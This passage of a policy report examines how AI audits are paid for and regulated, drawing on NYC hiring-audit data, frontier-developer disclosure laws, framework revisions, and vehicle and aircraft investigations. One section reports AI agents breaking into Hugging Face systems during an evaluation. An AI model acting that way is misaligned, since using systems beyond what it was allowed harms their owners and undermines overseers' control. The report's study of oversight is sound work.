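Credit rating agencies are closer to AI auditors in size and expertise. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Nobody assigned the payers at random, so something else could explain the difference, but one would expect this pattern if fees affected judgement.

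The European Union also relies on auditors paid by the companies they audit. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. No auditor can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

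These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but the platform still chooses its auditor. Gujarat limited auditors to three years and many still filed false reports, so the trial there gives little reason to think that rotation and rules about auditors' other services are enough. The European law may work better, because platforms have more to lose from a scandal than a small textile factory does.

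### Audit rules in the United States

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits of the largest AI developers (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). American lawmakers have since taken several approaches.

| Measure | Must companies have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Status in early December 2026 |
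|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The company | Signed in September; registration compulsory for auditors from 2029 |
| California expert group's proposals | Yes | Possibly the state | Published in November; not yet law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | The developer | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Yes | Not settled; verifiers would need a licence | Still a bill |
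| White House Accord | No, but the signatories promise to have one | Not specified | Signed in September; no legal force |

California's two new laws regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors will have to register, keep their reports for at least ten years and state the limits of each audit. They can't review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. This stops an engineer from joining an audit firm and immediately auditing the system they built. The general rule on business interests might also stop the firm from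 earning money from the same company in other ways, but the 12-month bar doesn't.

SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks. These auditors, which the state will call independent verification organisations, will have to disclose any funding that bears on their independence. Companies have some incentive to commission an audit from one of these organisations, because a court can take it into account if someone sues over harm caused by the model, though under the law the audit doesn't settle the case.

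Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for the credential by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts on 1 January 2029.

The order also set up a group of four experts, whose report Newsom released on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. They also want auditors' licences to be revocable, and ask the state to consider assigning auditors itself, which would bring California closer to the Gujarat rules. But the report deals only with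 catastrophic risk, so it doesn't propose this for hiring programs, where random assignment would be easiest.

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. According to another law-firm summary on Mondaq, its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, and must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. But much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The law lists subjects the framework must cover but leaves much of the substance to the developer, so a company that promises little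 will find it easier to pass.

The FRONTIER Act would apply nationwide. A June draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The bill that followed in July would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier did poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of verification and campaigns for it.

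The July version would also have barred states from imposing new audit duties on developers. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the revision would also let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Its full text had not come out by the end of November. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that two of three speakers on a December panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

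In the White House Accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that each company should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the reports. A company could therefore comply by hiring a friendly auditor and keeping the report private.

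### Anthropic, Accenture and the case for company payment

Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

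Accenture's appointment conflicts with that standard. A harsh report could cost Accenture more than the audit fee, which was also the worry about Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron, though this doesn't mean Accenture will hide anything. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators have also called on companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They want companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

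There is a reasonable case for letting companies pay. A company can sign a contract now, while Illinois's audits don't start until 2028 and Congress may not act for years. A large consulting firm can also assemble a big team quickly. CDT's guidelines for policymakers say a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and few non-profits employ all of these. Company payment also spares taxpayers the cost. Keith reports that Utah's lawmakers are looking for a way to introduce audits without expanding government.

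These are good arguments for using companies' money and hiring large firms, but weaker ones for letting each company choose its own auditor, because someone else could hire the same firms with the same money.

### Other ways to pay

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool used to hire the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, auditing six developers would cost $30 million a year, which is a manageable amount. Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and a legislature could extend such a charge to cover auditors' fees.

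A pool that companies pay into wouldn't remove the pressure that Saurous described. METR wasn't paid for its recent evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it still needs companies to give it access, and an evaluator in that position can worry about not being invited back. Any auditor the pool sent would therefore need a legal right of access, and the companies shouldn't control which auditor is sent.

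California's experts also propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing project. This seems a poor way to raise the money, because it makes thorough audits more expensive and so encourages companies to choose cheap ones. A charge based on revenue would avoid this problem.

Insurers have a more direct reason to want accurate audits, because an insurer that covers a car maker's crashes loses money if an auditor misses faulty brakes. Its position would be similar to that of the investors who paid for credit ratings. But an insurer cares only about harms that lead to claims. Rejected job applicants rarely know enough to sue, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy covers. An insurer could also raise its premium instead of insisting on a repair. Insurers therefore seem better suited to paying for audits of cars than of hiring programs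 or frontier models.

A public body could pay auditors or employ them itself. It doesn't depend on the company for business, and the law can give it access. But Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to have failed. Public bodies may also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and can end up relying on the industry's own experts, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing.

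Licensing has a similar weakness. CDT has warned of capture, where overseers come to serve the industry, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. The concern is realistic because Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over Illinois's law. Smaller developers might struggle to afford audits that cost a large company very little, although the Illinois law's revenue threshold exempts them for now.

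The power to revoke a licence does little unless someone checks the auditors' work. Gujarat's regulator had that power before the trial, but little way of knowing which auditors deserved to lose their licence. A sensible arrangement for frontier developers would have companies fund the audits, a public body assign the auditors, and a second team repeat the most important tests. Nobody has tried this in AI. Hiring software would be a good place to test it first, because there are enough employers to compare the new arrangement with the old one.

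## Field records of what disclosure duties produce

Laws that require audits usually also require companies to publish the results, and other laws require companies to publish facts about their systems without an audit. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain how publication is supposed to change what companies do. People use the published facts to decide what to buy or whether to sue, and companies improve their conduct to avoid losing money.

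Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed a letter grade from their latest health inspection. People see the grade at the door while deciding where to eat and need no training to understand it, so a restaurant with a C has an obvious reason to clean its kitchen. Even so, researchers disagree about whether the grades reduced food poisoning.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails because too much has to go right. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, the company has to publish them, and the reader has to find them, understand them and act on them. If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, disclosure would work only about a third of the time. People also receive far more disclosures than they can read. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites research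 which found that reading companies' privacy policies would take each person hundreds of hours a year.

This criticism is mainly about ordinary readers. Auditors, journalists and lawyers are paid to read dull documents, and one of them can act on behalf of thousands of people. For them, the important questions are whether the company publishes anything and whether they can check it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

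New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring law described in the first section, relies on job seekers to put pressure on employers. An employer has to post a summary of its bias audit and tell applicants that it uses a hiring program, so that they can apply elsewhere if they don't like what they read. The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer can post an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the program, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

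In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The employers with no published audit may not have broken the law. The law covers a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. The employer decides whether this describes its own hiring. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such program or has decided that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".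 When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers posted probably showed better results than average. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a related study, people who work in the audit industry said many of the programs on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

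An employer's lawyers may well advise it not to publish its ratio, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit and the expected penalty for posting nothing is small. That penalty is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. For an employer with one violation and a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is less than $5,500 a year.

### What the published audits left out

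For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, and found 116 in 44 reports. The audits covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That looks very different from nine in 386, partly because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if any of them is below 0.8.

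Many ratios were also less certain than they looked. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't stated their race or sex, and the calculation leaves these people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s passed, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true pass rate lies somewhere between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

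Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 are women who failed, the women's pass rate is 45/140, or 32%, and the ratio falls to 0.64. If all 40 are women who passed, the women's rate is 61%, which is higher than the men's 50%.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied this to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they were instead divided among the groups in the same way as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

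The city also lets auditors pool applicants from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, which hides differences between jobs. In the following invented case, the program favours men for both jobs.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 |
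| Analyst job | 32 of 80 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.63 |
| Both together | 48 of 100 (48%) | 53 of 100 (53%) | 0.91, in women's favour |

The selection rates for each job break the four-fifths rule, but the pooled rates satisfy it and are slightly higher for women. This happens because most of the women applied for the job that is easier to get. An auditor who had only the last row couldn't discover the problem.

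Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some audits used invented data, which the law allows when there are too few real applicants. A few of these gave imaginary applicants random scores, so they show nothing about how the program treats real people.

The law defines the impact ratio as a group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

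Old audits were hard to compare with new ones because employers often posted the new audit at the same web address, erasing the old one. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios came from a new program or new applicants.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

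Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had taken the 32 names from published lists of employers with audits. The department therefore couldn't find employers that broke the law in the simplest way, by posting nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants can't easily complain about a program nobody has told them about.

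The city says it has seen no evidence of widespread violations and has limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training and closer checks of published audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process to find violations without a complaint, so employers who post nothing will probably remain hard to catch. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.

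New York City's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these programs affect workers. Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law on these programs but left out the compulsory audit, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will have to tell applicants which program they use, what it is for and what data it analyses. The notice won't show whether the program treats men and women alike.

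### What frontier developers must publish or report

Three sets of rules call for the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

| Rules | What the public sees | What only regulators see | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
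|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| RAISE Act | The developer's safety framework | Regular reports | 72 hours |
| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risks | The full framework, its updates and a report on each model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

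The private reports matter because companies use some of their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what these models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. An auditor could compare such a report with the company's logs. But the public can't check a private report, so its value depends on whether the regulator has the staff to read it critically.

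Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe the data they used to train their models, but it is vague about the detail required, so companies can publish very little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) looked at the first filings and found that OpenAI's was short and general, with statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, and neither company's filing is much use to an auditor.

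### Changes that companies don't mention

A developer's safety framework is more useful to an auditor because it contains promises about when the company will test a model and what it will do if the results are bad. Illinois will have auditors check whether developers follow their frameworks. But companies can rewrite those promises. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification. The EU code calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and gives the company five business days to send the update to the EU's AI Office.

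In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader could learn from these explanations. He compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and looked for each important change in the company's account of the revision. He found 392 important changes in the eight revisions that came with an account. The accounts clearly identified 36% of these changes, covered only the general subject of another 34%, without what had changed or in which direction, and omitted the remaining 30%.

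One of these changes directly affects auditors. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version made outside testing optional, and OpenAI's 12-item list of changes left this out. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold partly by AI research doubling in speed compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates, but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

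Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakening changes, since the people who write these accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

So far there is no sign that SB 53's duty to justify changes has helped. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

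The percentages are uncertain because Zhu was the only person who classified the changes, and he relied heavily on Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Other Claude models often disagreed with him about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part. They mostly agreed with him about which changes an account didn't mention, so the 30% figure is probably more reliable than the 64% that includes the partial cases.

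The best remedy in the study was a marked-up copy showing every change. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Without one, an auditor can still compare the old and new texts if someone has kept the old one. Auditors should do this before they check a company against its framework, because otherwise they may certify that it keeps promises it has just weakened.

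### Scoring companies on openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of facts. Its researchers, most of them at American universities, score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The company gets a point for each question it discloses enough about, and can dispute its scores before publication.

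| Edition | Companies | Average score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Asked companies for reports, which could include newly released facts |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Asked for reports; searched for information on six companies themselves |

Scores rose in 2024 largely because of the new method, in which the researchers asked companies for information. In response, companies released new information on an average of about 17 questions each. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes new questions and several new companies, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the team made some questions harder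 to satisfy.

Some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The questions alone also can't explain the low scores. In 2025 xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, but IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all of the questions if it wants to.

The index is more useful to an auditor as a list of what companies haven't disclosed than as a score, because a high score doesn't mean that a company's statements are true or that its model is safe. No company in the 2025 edition adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Without that information, an auditor can't tell whether a model did well on a test because it is capable or because it had memorized the answers.

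### Why the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable

OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, although this seems to be the sort of event that a law on AI incidents should cover. Goyal and colleagues explain that SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in caused no known injuries, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation.

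Exempting evaluations makes some sense, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour and a regulator who received a report every time they succeeded would soon stop reading. But this holds only while the behaviour stays inside the test. A better rule would require a report whenever a model affects a system that its testers had no permission to use, whether or not anyone was hurt. The EU code comes closer to this, because its list of serious incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

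A duty to disclose only severe harm also leaves out near misses, which are more common than disasters and so give auditors more to learn from.

### Self-driving cars: takeovers and crashes

For about a decade, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and disengagements each year. A disengagement happens when the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. Newspapers have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement, which looks like a safety score.

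Miles per disengagement, as reported to California, is a poor measure for comparing the safety of self-driving cars. Waymo reported about 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 and about 8,000 in 2021. Its software is unlikely to have become nearly four times worse in a year, and it had greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco, where driving is harder. In 2022 Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement, more than five times Waymo's figure. The next year California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company withheld facts about the crash.

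Companies can also differ over which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its cars are just as good. The measure may therefore reward companies for taking more risk during tests. It is also of little use for judging commercial robotaxis, which carry passengers without a test driver.

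Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance under its Standing General Order. Crashes are a better basis for comparison than disengagements because people mostly agree on what counts as a crash. They are also harder to leave out of reports, since another driver, the police or an insurer often has a record.

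The federal reports still don't include the number of miles the cars drove, so they don't give crash rates. In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas. This doesn't show that Tesla's system was worse, because Tesla had a very large number of such cars on the road and received crash data from them automatically. Some other manufacturers might not have heard about a crash unless the owner complained.

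Waymo publishes its robotaxi mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. It found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Waymo has an interest in the result, but other researchers can count the crashes in the federal data and try a different comparison.

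Choosing the human figures is the hardest part. Police records miss many minor crashes, so researchers estimate the number missed. Robotaxis also drive on a different mix of roads from the average person. These problems are smaller for serious injuries, because the police hear about most of them. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion at this mileage, which is far below Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

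In 2025 Tesla had the written descriptions of its crashes removed from the public data as confidential business information. Outsiders could count the crashes but often couldn't tell whether the Tesla had hit another car or been hit by one. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date doesn't necessarily mean that the cars got safer.

### What makes a disclosure useful to an auditor

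The crash reports suggest how a city could improve its disclosure rules for hiring programs. Employers would file a table with a row for each job and group, showing how many people applied and how many passed, with a separate row for people whose race or sex is unknown. Anyone could then calculate the impact ratio, the gap between men and women, and the margin of error. They could also combine jobs in different ways, which they can't do if the employer publishes only a ratio.

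The city would have to specify what counts as an application and a pass, and which group to compare the others with. Each table would also need to state the program's version number and the dates covered. Gerchick and colleagues want a public body to keep all the audits in one place, in a standard machine-readable format, and to preserve the old ones. This would also stop employers from quietly replacing a bad result.

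Raw figures can reveal private information. If only two people from a small ethnic group apply for a job and neither passes, a published table could reveal that both failed. The city could publish combined figures for very small groups and let auditors see the full table under a confidentiality agreement.

The hardest problem is still the employer that files nothing. Nobody outside the company sees a hiring program reject an applicant, whereas other people usually notice a car crash. One solution would be to require every large employer in the city to file a return, even if only to state that it uses no such program. A missing return would then be a clear violation, and inspectors could check for false ones by visiting a sample of employers.

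Penalties also have to leave employers worse off for publishing nothing than for publishing a bad ratio. At present, publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the city will probably never contact an employer that publishes nothing. The better remedy seems to be to raise the chance of being caught and to let courts assume the worst about an employer that fails to publish required figures. Lawmakers could instead protect employers from lawsuits based on the figures they publish, but that would take away one of the main ways applicants could use them.

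## Case reports from investigations of vehicles and aircraft

Routine crash reports record when and where a car hit someone but rarely explain why. To find out, somebody has to recover the data, question the staff and read the company's documents. Outside investigators did this after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and after a robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. They found faults that tests and disclosures had not revealed to the public.

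### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

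The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
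| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong labels need not have been fatal, because a car should slow down for anything moving steadily sideways towards its lane. But each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was crossing. It was also not designed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

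The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it didn't brake. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the system waited one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't warn her during that second. Afterwards it could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

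The one-second wait attracted a lot of attention, but removing it would not have saved much speed. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres away. If it had braked at once at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or about 18 mph. However, the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been roughly 30 to 35 mph. The more serious failure was in the four seconds before, when there was still time to stop.

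Uber had also removed two safeguards. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second operator in each car. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the radars of that system and Uber's driving system might interfere with each other. After the crash, a British research centre sent a standard Volvo of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

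The remaining operator had driven the same route 73 times, and she spent about a third of the trip looking down. People pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails, a problem called automation complacency. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but its supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The division had no safety plan, and its head of operations also did the job of safety manager, despite having no experience in the field.

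### What could have caught the faults in Tempe

Uber's test mileage gave little evidence that its cars were safe. They had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Even if all the earlier trips had been independent and free of deaths, the rule of three would only have put the death rate below about one in 17,000 trips. If each trip covered the whole 11-mile loop, that limit is around 500 times the average death rate for human drivers.

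A test with a dummy crossing the road, especially one with a bicycle, would have been much more informative. A specification could also have required the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, but somebody would have had to think of that rule before the accident, when it was much less obvious.

Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators said they met them on test drives, but the software's designers hadn't allowed for them. Anyone who compared the training course with the design documents could have noticed the conflict. An auditor who asked for the safety plan and the records of camera checks would have learned that Uber had no plan and could not document how often it made the checks.

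Disclosure would probably have helped least. Federal guidance asked developers for a voluntary safety report but gave little detail on how to meet its goals, and nobody evaluated the reports. Uber published its first one eight months after the crash. Arizona let developers test without applying for permission. The NTSB recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require and evaluate the reports, and that Arizona have experts review a developer's safety plan before issuing a permit.

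### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

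In October 2018 a mechanic at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. The following day a new crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people.

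Flight recorders showed what MCAS had done. Congressional staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews to find out why Boeing had built it that way. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing also rejected an MCAS warning light and had references to MCAS removed from material for pilots, so most pilots didn't know it existed.

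The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, didn't know enough about MCAS either. During development, Boeing increased the largest single movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials working on certification and pilot training were unaware of the change. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Yet Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process.

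Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months as proof that the rules were inadequate. On that reading, the MAX passed verification but failed validation, like the car that missed pedestrians at night. The committee also concluded that MCAS didn't meet Boeing's own design requirements, so the verification itself was faulty. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is harsher than the inspector general's, but both reports conclude that the FAA's oversight was weak.

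A simple specification that no single sensor failure may cause the software to push the nose down repeatedly would have exposed the flaw in the design. Boeing's eventual repair follows much the same idea, as MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. Testing the system with a false sensor reading and pilots who hadn't heard of MCAS would also have been revealing. Boeing already had a worrying result from its own test pilot, who knew the system. If it had reported that result to the FAA, the agency could have challenged the four-second assumption before the aircraft carried passengers.

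### Boeing employees who certified for the FAA

The FAA lets approved companies do much of its certification work. At Boeing, selected employees check for the agency whether the company's designs meet the rules. The arrangement is useful because these employees know the aircraft and can talk in person with the engineer who designed a part, and because the FAA would need a far larger staff to replace them. The FAA's safety record also supports the arrangement. In *Department of Transportation OIG's Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general acknowledges that this record has historically been excellent.

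Boeing paid these employees, and its managers influenced their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. According to the House committee, some of the employees knew of concerns about the MAX, including the test pilot's slow reaction, and didn't pass them on to the FAA. They had the access that outside auditors usually lack, but the FAA learned little from it.

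Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee who certifies on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with their work can be fined. The Act limits what the FAA may delegate when a design feature is new and critical to safety. It also requires large manufacturers to have a formal safety management system, which the NTSB had recommended for Uber.

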